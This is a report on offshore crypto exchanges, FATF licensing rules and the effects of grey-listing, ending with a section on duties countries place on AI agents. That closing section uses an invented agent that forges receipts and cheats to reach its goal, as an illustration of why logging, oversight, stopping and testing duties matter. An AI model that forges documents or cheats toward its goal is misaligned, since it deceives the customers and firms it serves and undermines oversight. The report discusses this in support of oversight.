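According to *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the crypto exchange had an official policy against serving American customers from 2017 but advertised to them anyway, and some employees advised applicants to give false details. American customers traded more than $1 trillion on the exchange between 2018 and early 2024, and more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions and criminal proceeds passed through it. The company's lawyer stressed that the settlement contained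 no money-laundering charges (Claims Journal, 2025).

The case shows that the company was based in Seychelles, but not that it moved there. It was already running the exchange in 2017, a year before the FATF extended its standard to crypto, so that standard is unlikely to be the reason for its location. American registration rules applied to the company, and its group knew how to meet them, because an American affiliate, OKCoin USA, had registered. The group still accepted American customers through the Seychelles company, which had not registered.

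It is hard to tell whether the company profited from this overall. American customers brought in hundreds of millions of dollars in fees and profits, and the forfeiture may have taken back most of that. But for about seven years, large American trading firms also made the company's market more liquid and so more attractive to everyone else.

### Customers on an affiliate's books

French and Spanish investigators had trouble getting customer records even from exchanges with offices in their own countries. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) includes an account from each country's financial intelligence unit. In France, a local VASP answered requests by saying that another branch of its global group served the customers. In several instances, that branch was in a country with weak crypto rules or none.

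Spanish VASPs, which had legal duties, gave the same answer, that they did not serve the customers. But the supposed branch turned out to be an independent company that only processed data. It held the customer information but had no VASP licence where it was located, and so no legal duties. It also disputed a foreign agency's authority to ask for that information. The Spanish unit then asked its counterparts in the countries concerned, but this did not always work, especially when the group operated through small intermediaries in several places.

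A German drug case shows how long this can take. Investigators traced about €800,000 in crypto to an offshore exchange, which told them that the account fell under a jurisdiction in south-eastern Europe and that they would need legal assistance from abroad. For a relative's account, it pointed them to another European country. The money had come from an account in the name of the suspect's mother, which someone had opened with a neighbouring country's identity documents but had only ever used from Germany. After a German court ordered the seizure, getting the coins took about four more months and several reminders.

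Intelligence units told the FATF that they see this pooling of customers in several global groups, but nobody has counted the cases. A group can also have ordinary reasons to run one platform worldwide, since having more traders on it gives everyone better prices.

### Indian traders after the 1% tax

The best measurements of customers switching come from India, although the trigger was a tax rather than an anti-laundering rule. From April 2022, India taxed crypto profits at 30% and did not let traders set losses against gains. From 1 July, it also required a deduction of 1% from the value of most sales, which Indian exchanges would usually withhold. *A new tax in the world's largest crypto market has derailed trading* (McGregor, 2022) reported that volume on WazirX, a large Indian exchange, had fallen 68% within days.

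The deduction is severe for frequent traders because it applies to the whole sale, not just the profit. Gautam and Sharma (2024), in *Taxes and Takedowns*, simulated a market-maker, a trader who earns a small margin by repeatedly buying and selling. With a 0.1% margin and 200 turnovers of capital a month, the market-maker lost about 90% of its working capital in the first month, and refunds came only much later. With a 0.01% deduction, the same capital grew by 9%. Indian exchanges supplied some of the inputs, but losses on this scale would give such traders a clear reason to leave. When they leave, prices get worse for everyone who stays.

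Most of the research comes from one New Delhi think tank, the Esya Centre (2022), which called its first study the first empirical estimate of the tax's effect on exchanges. A later study for the centre, *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source* (Gautam, 2023), estimated that three to five million Indians had moved to foreign platforms. Gautam compared changes in Indians' use of Indian and foreign exchanges after each tax event. Immediately after the government announced the taxes in February 2022, downloads of the Indian apps fell 42% relative to the foreign ones and weekly active users fell 45%, but web traffic fell only 3%.

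The comparison group weakens this design because it consists of the foreign exchanges that departing users moved to. Each person who switches lowers the figures for the exchange they left and raises those for the comparison group, so the method can detect a shift but will tend to exaggerate its size. Gautam adds that the data firms smooth their figures, that some users disguise their location, and that frequent traders may have left at a higher rate.

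Gautam also put the offshore share of Indians' trading between July 2022 and October 2023 at more than 90%. The domestic part of that estimate is well supported, because trading on Indian exchanges implied about 249 crore rupees of deducted tax (a crore is ten million) and the government collected 258 crore. The offshore part depends on a daily figure for Binance, the world's largest exchange, which Gautam scaled up using web traffic and applied to all 458 days.

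That daily figure is about six times the rupee trade that Gautam observed directly on Binance's peer-to-peer market, where users pay each other by bank transfer while the exchange holds the coins. Gautam had asked executives at seven Indian exchanges how such trade relates to total volume, so the 90% may rest partly on their answers. But the observed trade alone was 8% larger than the combined volume of all the Indian exchanges in the study, which puts the offshore share above half without any scaling. Gautam had no matching figures from before July 2022, so the data do not show how much trade moved because of the tax.

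Gautam and Sharma did have figures from before the tax. They compared three Indian exchanges with nine global ones in seven periods. In the table, the level before the announcement is 1, and the last column is the Indian figure divided by the global one.

| Period | Global volume | Indian volume | Indian relative to global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Dec 2021 – 31 Jan 2022 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Feb – Mar 2022, taxes announced | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
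| Apr – Jun 2022, profits tax in force | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.37 |
| Jul 2022 – Jan 2023, 1% deduction in force | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Feb – 27 Dec 2023 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 28 Dec 2023 – 11 Jan 2024, blocking announced | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 12 Jan – 18 Mar 2024, blocking in force | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

Gautam and Sharma write that Indian exchanges lost almost 92% of their volume to foreign ones once the 1% deduction began. But global volume also fell 79% in a general slump. If Indian exchanges had kept pace with the world, they would have been at 21% of their old volume instead of 8%. Their volume was therefore about 62% lower than the global slump alone would explain, and that gap needs a local cause. Until July 2022 they were doing better than the world market, which suggests the cause was the 1% deduction rather than the profits tax, although some traders probably rushed to sell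 before the deduction began.

Trouble with banks could explain part of the fall. Gautam lists a "shadow banking ban" in India alongside the tax, and an exchange that struggles to take deposits will lose customers at any tax rate. The evidence also comes partly from the crypto industry, which wants a lower tax. India's crypto industry association supplied data or helped with the surveys, and the account of India in the FATF's report on offshore providers relies on analyses by regulated firms. The Esya studies also recommend a lower tax.

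Estimates of lost revenue are even weaker. ThePrint reported a later Esya estimate that more than 6,000 crore rupees had gone uncollected since July 2022. Gautam's earlier estimate was 1% of all estimated offshore trading, as if people who left to avoid the tax would have traded just as much while paying it.

Anti-laundering rules alone would probably drive away fewer customers than a 1% charge on every sale, because a licence or an identity check costs a frequent trader far less. The rules do seem to have some effect, since offshore platforms serving India advertise how little information they ask for.

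### Mining machines after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that process transactions in return for new coins. Mining is the clearest case in crypto of computing hardware crossing borders, although it does not make a firm a VASP. China cracked down on mining in June 2021 and imposed a blanket ban in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where mining takes place using location data from cooperating mining pools, groups of miners that combine their computing power.

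China's measured share of the world's mining power dropped to zero in July and August 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the United States now led, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. By January 2022, China's share had recovered to 21.1%, second to the United States at 37.8%, according to Forkast. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) attributes the recovery to covert mining.

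Bitcoin mining in China probably never fell to zero. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports the Cambridge researchers' suggestion that miners used foreign proxies to hide their location until they felt safe. Machines that seemed to leave in July and return in September may have stayed in China, in which case the data overstate both the exodus and the return.

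The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that China's share had already fallen before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%. Shares are slightly misleading as a measure of relocation, because scrapping every Chinese machine would have raised the American share from 16.8% to 31% without any machine crossing a border.

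Leaving China out of the total avoids this problem. The United States had about 17% of mining outside China in September 2019, 31% in April 2021 and 48% in January 2022. So American mining was already growing faster than mining elsewhere outside China before the ban, and its share rose faster afterwards. Some of the new capacity must have been relocated Chinese machines, and some was probably new equipment. The ban probably had a large effect but did not come close to ending mining in China. Even on figures that include covert miners, China's share more than halved between April 2021 and January 2022.

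### Nested accounts and a coin that resists freezing

An offshore firm can also reach customers through an account at a larger exchange, much as a small foreign bank makes payments through an account at a big bank. This is called nesting. The small firm collects orders from its own customers and trades for them through its account, so the larger exchange sees one client where there may be thousands. Nesting can be a legitimate way for a small firm to gain access to a bigger market.

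At Binance, large trading firms could open subaccounts for their own clients, and Binance at first had poor controls over who used them. Suex and Garantex, two exchanges that the US Treasury later sanctioned, operated inside Binance through such subaccounts. BestMixer, a service that obscured where coins came from, had several accounts there and made thousands of transactions at or just under the size at which Binance asked for identification. In a November 2023 settlement, Binance agreed to stop opening anonymous subaccounts.

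Nesting makes the number of licensed exchanges a weaker measure of control, because an unlicensed exchange can operate through a licensed one. In Estonia, an unlicensed provider signed up with a licensed VASP as if it were a private individual. Its trades looked like the work of a commercial computer program in their pace and pattern, and the clients' email addresses contained the name of a trading platform. The VASP still treated the accounts as ordinary retail customers, and it later lost its licence.

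A Cambodian conglomerate, which US authorities identify as Huione Group, launched a supposedly unfreezable stablecoin after another issuer froze more than $29 million linked to it. The conglomerate issued the coin on several public blockchains and on one of its own, which made the money harder to trace.

In its July update, FATF attributes the new coin directly to the freeze. The order of events fits, but the group could also have launched the coin to earn money from it. It is less clear whether the coin resisted freezing in practice, because holders still need someone to exchange it for ordinary money, and regulated exchanges can refuse. In October 2025 the United States also took a special measure against the group as a foreign institution of primary money-laundering concern. The freeze worked on the $29 million, but it also gave the group a reason to avoid the issuer that froze it.

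### Licensing firms that have no office

The main legal response is activity-based licensing, the option of requiring a licence from foreign firms that serve residents. Its use barely changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 37 of 80 jurisdictions (46%) had taken it up. In 2026, 39 of the 89 that license VASPs created or located on their territory (44%) also licensed some foreign ones, and another four reported a rule only for foreign ones. FATF gives a lower figure for 2026, 39 of 114 (34%), but the 114 include 21 that answered "other", and only 95 countries reported having any licensing requirement.

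Countries draw the line in different places. In Argentina, a foreign firm must register if it meets any one of four tests:

- it uses a local web domain;
- it has arrangements for receiving residents' money;
- it directs its services at residents;
- it earns more than 20% of its worldwide turnover from them.

Hong Kong looks at active marketing, including the language and currency of advertisements. The United Kingdom's rules cover any promotion that could have an effect there, even if the firm aimed it at someone else. Australia, by contrast, allows foreign VASPs to serve Australians, and a firm needs a geographic link to the country before it can register.

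The European Union and Argentina also exempt customers who approach a foreign firm entirely on their own initiative. This respects people's freedom to shop abroad, but it also legally allows the kind of switching that happened in India, if the foreign firm has not advertised.

Many firms do not accept that these laws apply to them. New Zealand's supervisor wrote to 20 offshore VASPs in 2025, and 12 argued that its rules did not cover them because they had no physical presence there. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 150 firms before new British rules on crypto promotions took effect in October 2023, and only 24 answered.

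Several countries require firms that do apply to have someone local whom the supervisor can question. Some VASPs had met earlier requirements by appointing "dummy" officers with no access to customer records. India now requires a full-time compliance officer who lives in India, works only for that VASP and can see all of its customer data. Officials interview the candidate before they register the firm. Singapore requires a resident executive director, a compliance officer based there and an office that the public can visit. These rules should make it harder for firms to refer every question abroad, but FATF gives no figures on whether firms now answer requests faster.

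Japan has the clearest success. Its regulator warned Binance for serving residents without registration. Binance then bought a registered Japanese exchange, checked its Japanese customers' identities again, and moved them and their data to that exchange. By 30 November 2023 it had stopped letting them trade on its global platform. The regulator had thus reversed, for Japanese customers, the pooling that had frustrated the French and the Spanish. FATF reports that some foreign firms buy a licensed company to avoid the vetting that a new applicant would face, but the purchase was useful in Japan because the regulator attached conditions to it.

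### Blocking, app stores and banks

Other exchanges ignored Japan's warnings, and in early 2025 the regulator asked Apple and Google to remove the exchanges' apps. Britain's regulator has sent the two companies more than 60 such requests, issued over 2,300 alerts about illegal promotions and helped to take down more than 1,000 scam websites. Neither country has published how many residents stopped using the firms as a result.

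In December 2023 India's government decided to block the websites of nine foreign exchanges, and the block took effect on 12 January 2024. Gautam and Sharma concluded that the block had little effect. They estimated that rupee trading on Binance's peer-to-peer market fell by about 5% and then rose to almost five times its earlier level, and they point out that users can get round a website block.

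Their own figures are a bit more encouraging. Relative to global volume, trading on Indian exchanges rose from 0.52 of its pre-tax level in most of 2023 to 0.71 after the block. The number of people depositing money with them doubled, from 21% to 43% of the pre-tax level. Some of this recovery came before the websites were blocked, and a rising market was bringing traders back everywhere. The fivefold increase is also uncertain, because Gautam and Sharma inferred volumes from advertisements and scaled them down by a factor calibrated in 2023. The block seems to have recovered a minority of the lost business, since Indian volume was still 88% below its starting level.

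Offshore platforms also need a way to take in and pay out ordinary money. In India they have used domestic payment systems and sent withdrawals through locally registered exchanges. The government can put pressure on the local firms involved, and sometimes those firms help. One Indian VASP reported suspicious transfers from a Caribbean platform that looked like a gambling site but was converting crypto for Indian residents, and the authorities blocked the platform. But as customers leave the local exchanges, those exchanges will have fewer such transfers to report.

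Between 2021 and 2023, Nigeria in effect barred its banks from dealing with any VASP, licensed or not, and users went to offshore platforms instead. A 2025 law gives the securities regulator clear power to license VASPs, and banks can now check for a licence and refuse firms without one. The newer approach leaves customers a legal option, but it is too recent for anyone to know whether they have taken it.

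### Prosecution and requests for help

Prosecution has produced the largest penalties. In its 2023 settlements, Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion to resolve the US Justice Department's investigation. The Treasury's penalties included $3.4 billion from its financial-crime bureau and nearly $1 billion from its sanctions office. OKX has also changed, at least formally, and is paying an outside consultant until February 2027 to help keep American customers off its platform.

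Both firms wanted American customers and their liquidity, which gave prosecutors leverage. A small country has much less leverage, and a firm might abandon its market rather than comply. Enforcement was slow even in the United States, where the OKX case ended more than seven years after the conduct began.

Most investigators want records of one suspect's account rather than to prosecute the exchange, and their results are poor. The exchange may say that it has no licence in the investigator's country and refer the request to another jurisdiction, whose authorities may refer it to a third. FATF reports that answers can take months, and in some cases up to a year. Money can leave an account in minutes, so by then the records may be useful only as evidence.

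In a survey of seven Eurasian countries, several authorities said that exchanges abroad replied faster and more often when requests went through the supervisor or financial intelligence unit in the exchange's home country than when they came directly. An exchange can more easily tell a foreign police force than its own supervisor that it has no duty to reply. Nigeria's securities regulator has similarly used the country's financial intelligence unit to find out who owned certain VASPs. Both methods depend on the home country having an agency that can demand the records, and FATF warns that without one, host countries' measures are "inherently limited and reactive".

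A case from the Cayman Islands shows how much a willing home regulator can help. In December 2023 its monetary authority began investigating a VASP registered there, found links to companies in Abu Dhabi's financial centre, and contacted that centre's regulator. The two regulators found that the owner had overridden the firm's anti-money-laundering controls and that the group was sending payments through an unlicensed company. The Cayman authority cancelled the registration, and the Abu Dhabi regulator imposed penalties of $8.85 million and banned the owner.

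### Whether weak jurisdictions stay weak

Seychelles, the home of OKX, is one of the countries whose rating has risen to largely compliant. It now reports having a licensing law, inspections, enforcement action and the Travel Rule, though it does not yet require stablecoin issuers to get a licence. Assessors gave the same rating to four other places with a reputation as offshore havens: the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Gibraltar and Malta. Denmark and Poland have lower ratings.

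A haven might improve because attracting many exchanges puts it in the FATF's table of major markets, where other governments can see what it has and has not done. A bad rating then carries a risk of grey-listing, which could hurt the banks and company-formation businesses that a small financial centre depends on. A country with hardly any crypto business gets less attention and has less to lose by doing nothing.

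So the list of weak jurisdictions changes, and a firm that wants light rules may have to keep moving. FATF expects such firms to have fewer choices as more countries adopt the standard, but some remain. Panama had still not decided in 2026 whether to allow VASPs, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had a licensing law but had not assessed its risks. FATF does not track where exchanges re-register, so it is unclear whether Seychelles' new rules have changed how its exchanges behave or only which exchanges stay. Foreign investigators will learn more from how quickly Seychelles' supervisor gets them an exchange's records than from the country's rating.

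## What grey-listing changes and what it does not

Fear of the grey list may have pushed Seychelles to tighten its crypto rules, but the list itself carries no penalty. Any harm would come from how banks and investors react to the announcement, and the evidence on their reaction is mixed.

### Getting on the list and off it

The process starts with a mutual evaluation. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) describe the usual steps in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. The FATF's secretariat agrees on a timetable with the country at least six months before the visit. About five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, then spend about ten working days there. At least 27 weeks pass before the plenary discusses the report, while the assessors and the government argue over the draft. The plenary decides the final text.

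A bad report leads to a review before any listing. In the round of evaluations behind the present list, the FATF opened a review if a country had either of the two lowest grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations, or on three of the six it treats as essential. Those six cover the criminal offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, asset freezes, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. Very poor marks for results also led to a review.

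The country then had about a year to repair the faults, but in practice the time between report and listing was longer. The FATF listed Kuwait in February 2026, 20 months after its June 2024 report. For the other three countries added to the list in 2026, Papua New Guinea, Iraq, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, the gap was between 17 and 19 months.

A listed country agrees to an action plan that sets specific tasks without defining how much progress is enough. In its June 2026 statement, FATF (2026) asks Angola to demonstrate an increase in money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, but does not say how large the increase must be.

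The FATF updates the list every February, June and October. Once it judges that a country has substantially completed its plan, it sends a team to check that the reforms have begun and that the government still supports them. It approved such visits in June 2026 for the four countries that left the list that October.

| Country | Listed | Removed | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | March 2022 | February 2024 | just under 2 years |
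| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 2 years |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| Nigeria | February 2023 | October 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| South Africa | February 2023 | October 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 3 years |
| Mozambique | October 2022 | October 2025 | 3 years |
| DR Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 4 years |
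| Burkina Faso | February 2021 | October 2025 | 4 years 8 months |

Including the wait before listing, even countries that get off the grey list can easily spend four or five years between a bad report and removal. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and all of their deadlines have expired.

It is unclear what happens to a country that does not complete its action plan. The deadlines for all ten items in Vietnam's plan passed in May 2025, according to 品傳媒. In October 2026 the FATF said it would consider "next steps" if Vietnam did not make tangible improvements by its next meeting, in February 2027. The obvious next step is the black list, but the FATF rarely moves countries there. The main recent example is Myanmar, which it moved from the grey list to the black list in October 2022.

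The grey list shrank from 24 countries to 18 between October 2025 and October 2026, as the FATF removed ten and added four. Countries may be reforming faster than others are failing. The timing of evaluations may also explain the drop, because one round has ended and the next began only in late 2025. The FATF now gives each evaluated country a roadmap of key actions with deadlines (FATF 2026), so the first listings from the new round are probably still some way off.

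### Why a list that bans nothing costs money

Suppose a Kenyan flower grower sells roses to a shop in Chicago. The grower's bank has no branch in the United States, so it keeps an account with a large New York bank, called its correspondent bank, which receives the dollars for it. The correspondent bank earns a small fee on each payment and risks a very large fine if some of the money turns out to be criminal.

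When the FATF grey-lists Kenya, the New York bank breaks no rule by carrying on as before. But many banks assign countries risk classes in their compliance software and change the class when the FATF publishes its statement. Staff may then hold payments while they ask questions, or lower the limits on what the Kenyan bank can send. The New York bank may also decide that the account is no longer worth the trouble and close it, which bankers call de-risking. The grower, who has done nothing wrong, may never learn the reason.

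The FATF does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it asks governments not to disrupt remittances or humanitarian aid. Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, repeats in *International cooperation* (2026) that banks should not cut off entire classes of customers. By contrast, the FATF tells countries to end correspondent relationships with banks from North Korea, which is on the black list, and to close those banks' branches.

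If every bank closely followed the FATF's advice, grey-listing would do a country little harm, and governments would have less reason to avoid it. Much of the pressure comes from banks being more cautious than the FATF asks them to be.

Some governments also attach legal duties to the list. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows the FATF's, and EU law requires banks to make extra checks on business with those countries. The two lists do not change at the same time. The United Arab Emirates left the FATF's list in February 2024 but stayed on the EU's until the summer of 2025, after the European Parliament had blocked an earlier attempt to remove it.

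### What the studies found

The cleanest result comes from one of the oldest studies, Collin and colleagues (2016), which used monthly data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments, but there was no consistent effect on the number they sent. This is what the correspondent-bank explanation would predict, since the cautious banks are mostly outside the listed countries. The study counted payments rather than dollars, so if banks turned away small payments first, the loss in money would be less than 7 to 10%.

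Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a much larger effect on capital. In their sample of emerging and developing economies, inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the list. They chose their control variables with the lasso, a machine-learning method that picks the few useful variables out of a long list of candidates.

Lagarda and Verastegui took up that method and tried to improve on it. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF listed at some point between 2000 and 2024. They looked at capital flows, foreign-exchange transactions and bank messages, and started from an equation of this form:

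*y* = β₀ + δ*z* + β₁*X* + β₂*W* + ε

Here *y* is a financial flow in one country and one quarter, *z* marks the quarters around a listing, *X* and *W* are conditions at home and in the world economy, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is δ, the effect of listing.

The difficulty lies in *X* and *W*. A country with a failing government may lose investors and also be listed, and a study that does not account for the failing government will wrongly attribute the lost investment to the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui used an algorithm to choose the variables that predict the flows and, separately, those that predict listing, then controlled for both sets. They also used a related technique to remove the part of the flows and the part of the listings that the controls could predict, and compared what was left.

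By these methods, banking and capital inflows were lower by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around a listing, or $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter in an economy that produces $400 billion a year. Outflows changed less, and the results for them were less stable.

Lagarda and Verastegui also tested for a sudden change in inflows when a listing was published, reasoning that banks' risk software changes overnight while a country's institutions do not. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which they treat as a lower bound because banks can read the evaluation report and start to adjust long before the listing.

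Quarterly data make it hard to tell when flows changed. The June 2026 statement came out on the 19th, with 11 days left in the quarter. If that quarter is counted as the first after a listing, most of its flows came before the listing, and the estimate will tend to be too small. But a coup or a bank failure in the same quarter would look like an effect of the list, and with 45 listed countries, a few such events could affect the estimate.

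After a country left the list, only 40 to 70% of the lost inflow returned. In the $400 billion economy, that leaves a shortfall of $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion a quarter. A correspondent bank that has closed an account has to vet the customer again, and it may not bother for a small market. Another reason may be that other lists take time to remove the country, as the EU's did with the United Arab Emirates.

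Three other studies found little or no effect. Kudrle (2009) looked at 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found little systematic effect on their share of international banking. Balakina and colleagues (2017) used yearly data for 126 countries and found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign claims, though money going out seemed to rise. Farias and de Almeida (2014) found that stock markets and exchange rates hardly reacted to the FATF's statements.

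These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the years Kudrle studied fall under an earlier scheme, a single blacklist of "non-cooperative" places that the FATF ran from 2000 to 2006, whereas the present pair of lists dates from around 2010. A drop that lasts a few months may also not show up in yearly figures. And if banks make half of their adjustment before the announcement, a study that compares the weeks before and after it will find only half of the effect, or none distinguishable from noise.

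None of this explains why the IMF estimate is three to six times as large as the newer one. The two papers cover different countries and years, and Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effects of a country's other problems. Their narrower question probably accounts for part of the gap. The 7.6% figure is too high to use as a forecast for a typical country. A fall in inflows of one or two per cent of GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies with open markets, is easier to defend.

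All of these figures leave out money that moves by other routes. The foreign-exchange data do not include stablecoins or money-transfer shops, and Lagarda and Verastegui warn that people may switch to them when banks become slow and expensive. If so, listing a country for weak controls could push some of its payments into the channels where controls are weakest. Lagarda and Verastegui did not measure how much money moves this way, and the amount could be small.

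### What listed countries did

The United Arab Emirates is the most interesting case for crypto because so many exchanges operate there. In 2022, the year the country was grey-listed, Dubai set up a regulator that deals only with crypto. Abu Dhabi's financial centre already licensed VASPs, and its regulator later fined the group behind the Cayman exchange that lost its registration. The FATF took the country off the list without waiting for a better grade on Recommendation 15, which is still "partially compliant" and dates from 2021, before the listing. That grade probably understates the present rules, but leaving the list is still poor evidence that a country has fixed its crypto supervision.

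Listing does not seem to have deterred investors from the Emirates either. According to UN figures, foreign direct investment rose by about a third in 2023, the country's only full year on the list, though it might have risen more without the listing. But the Emirates is a rich financial hub with many banking relationships, so it has more alternatives than Mozambique when a correspondent bank becomes cautious.

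South Africa brought crypto firms under its anti-laundering law in December 2022, two months before the FATF listed it, and its Travel Rule took effect in April 2025, six months before removal. Nigeria lifted its ban on banks dealing with VASPs and passed its new licensing law while it was on the list. The timing suggests the FATF's attention helped in both countries. But many countries passed crypto laws in those years without being on the list, so some of this would have happened anyway. The FATF removed both countries from the list in October 2025, together with Mozambique and Burkina Faso. A year is too short to know whether enforcement will last once the FATF's visits stop.

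The FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the grey list in February 2026. Kuwait had made "significant progress" on the vast majority of the assessors' recommendations and had only three items left, which concern estate agents and dealers in precious metals, company ownership records, and cash carried across the border. Its case shows that a government can do most of what the assessors ask and still be listed. Papua New Guinea had made progress on some of its recommendations. Both countries chose not to report in June, so it is too early to judge either.

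### Whether crypto failings alone can put a country on the list

No country is known to have been grey-listed for failing Recommendation 15. Under the tests described above, this would have been nearly impossible. Recommendation 15 is one of 40 grades and not among the essential six, so a country could fail it completely and never come up for review.

Some action plans mention crypto, usually as one line among many. One of the nine items in Iraq's plan includes a legal framework for VASPs alongside work on informal money transfer. One of Bulgaria's ten included controls on who may enter the VASP market, which Bulgaria would have needed anyway because the EU's crypto licensing law came fully into force at the end of 2024. Kenya's plan does not mention crypto, although Kenya has not finished its Travel Rule.

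Assessors rate the British Virgin Islands' crypto law largely compliant, but 品傳媒 reports that the territory's action plan requires stronger supervision of VASPs. Here the FATF did use the grey list to press a jurisdiction to close the gap between its law and its results.

A lack of crypto rules did not stop Cambodia or Panama from leaving the grey list. The FATF removed Cambodia in February 2023, two years after assessors had graded it not compliant on Recommendation 15. The Cambodian conglomerate with its own stablecoin laundered money throughout that period and continued afterwards. Panama left the list in October 2023 and by 2026 had still not decided whether to allow VASPs.

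The FATF's new review of major crypto markets may change this. A second batch of results will follow in October 2027, according to 品傳媒. The FATF has promised faster follow-up and training, but has not named the countries or published the criteria for choosing them. If a bad result in this review could by itself lead to a listing, Argentina and Cambodia would have more reason to hurry.

### Objections to the list

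One complaint about grey-listing is that governments learn to satisfy the FATF rather than catch launderers. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025) argue that listing can damage developing economies and trap them in cycles of superficial compliance. The list's history gives them some support, since at least half of the 18 countries on it in October 2026 had been on it before, including Kenya, Vietnam and Nepal, which left in 2014, and Iraq, which left in 2018.

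Some countries probably returned to the list because the tests became harder, since earlier listings were based mainly on laws and later ones also on results. But a country that had built a working system the first time should have found the harder test easier to pass. The action plans do not help much here either, because a prosecutor who must show more money-laundering cases can charge more couriers without pursuing the bankers.

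The costs also fall unevenly. In October 2026 six of the 18 countries were among the UN's least developed: Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. Yemen's government probably could not supervise estate agents properly in its present state. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and De Koker and colleagues (2023) found that official aid and multilateral lending fall too. So a poor country can lose money it needs to pay for the reforms.

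The FATF has accepted part of this criticism. In October 2024 it changed its rules to prioritise reviews of its own members, high-income countries and countries with larger financial sectors. It will normally not review the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. The change applies to the new round of evaluations, so it has had little time to affect the list, and it does not help countries already on it.

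The complaint that the FATF favours powerful states is harder to answer. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list. That does not prove favouritism, since rich countries generally have better laws and more investigators, and the FATF has listed some of its own members, such as Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa. But its treatment of the United States and Russia is difficult to defend as even-handed.

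In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, and the lowest grade for results in the same area. Its other grades were good enough to keep it well clear of a review. The FATF raised the grade for the rules in 2024, after a new law required companies to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from this requirement. Assessors visited in March 2026 and almost certainly noticed the exemption. Even if their report is bad, the United States would not join the grey list before about 2028 if it followed Kuwait's timetable.

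It is also unclear what a listing would do to the United States. Grey-listing puts pressure on a country because foreign banks can refuse to handle its payments. Few banks could refuse to handle dollars, and American banks do much of the refusing when other countries are listed.

The FATF blacklisted Russia in 2000 under the earlier scheme, removed it in 2002 after it passed new laws, and admitted it as a member in 2003. The FATF suspended Russia's membership after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has never put it on the current grey list or blacklist, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist it. This is partly because assessors rated Russia fairly well in 2019, and the lists are supposed to follow those ratings. The FATF also decides by consensus, so a few friendly governments can prevent a listing. Western sanctions have in any case cut off many Russian banks far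 more thoroughly than grey-listing would.

These cases fit a pattern in which the list puts the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign banks and have few allies in the plenary. Those are not always the countries through which most dirty money passes.

### Whether money laundering falls

Most of this evidence is about money in general. Lagarda and Verastegui say they measured pressure on formal finance, not any reduction in money laundering. The entire fall in payments could be honest trade that banks found too much trouble to handle, and launderers may be better at preparing paperwork than honest businesses such as flower growers.

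There is better evidence that listing changes laws. Morse (2019) found that listed countries became more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF wanted. Such laws may still go unenforced, as many crypto laws do.

There is little evidence that grey-listing reduces money laundering itself. According to GCFFC, participants at the Vilnius summit complained that compliance spending runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while confiscation stays small and nobody measures the preventive effect. Pol (2020) estimated in *Anti-money laundering* that the global system confiscates less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds. The estimate relies on a guess at total proceeds, because criminals do not report their income, and it ignores crimes that the rules deter. Even if the true share were ten times higher, it would still be under 1%.

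Even the heavy pressure of the black list has limits. In October 2026 the FATF noted that North Korea had increased its connections with the international financial system. It also called again on Myanmar to deal with extensive fraud and scam activity, four years after blacklisting it. Both are extreme cases, and they don't show that listing achieves nothing in Bulgaria or South Africa. But governments that can do without foreign banks, or that profit from the crime, have little reason to respond.

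Researchers could test the effect more directly with crypto than with cash. Analysis firms already label blockchain addresses that belong to scams, thefts and particular exchanges. Researchers could compare how much money from the scam and theft addresses reached a country's exchanges before and after its listing, and check whether that money moved to exchanges in neighbouring countries.

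## What countries now require of AI agents

The FATF can grade countries because nearly all of them have accepted the same recommendations. No equivalent text exists for AI agents, so a comparison has to start from the duties each government has chosen. Six duties appear in several jurisdictions: identifying an agent and its operator, keeping logs, having a person oversee the agent, being able to stop it, reporting serious incidents, and testing before release.

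The invented agent that forges receipts for Brazilian customers shows what each duty is for. If the agent had to identify itself, the phone company would know that a machine wrote the complaint and which firm was responsible. Logs would show when the forgeries began. An overseer might spot them, and would then need a way to stop the agent. An incident report would warn other firms that use the same model, and a test before release might have revealed that the agent cheats when cheating helps it reach its goal.

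The table gives the status of each duty in December 2026. "In force" means the duty applies to some agents, or to the models inside them, though possibly only a small share of them.

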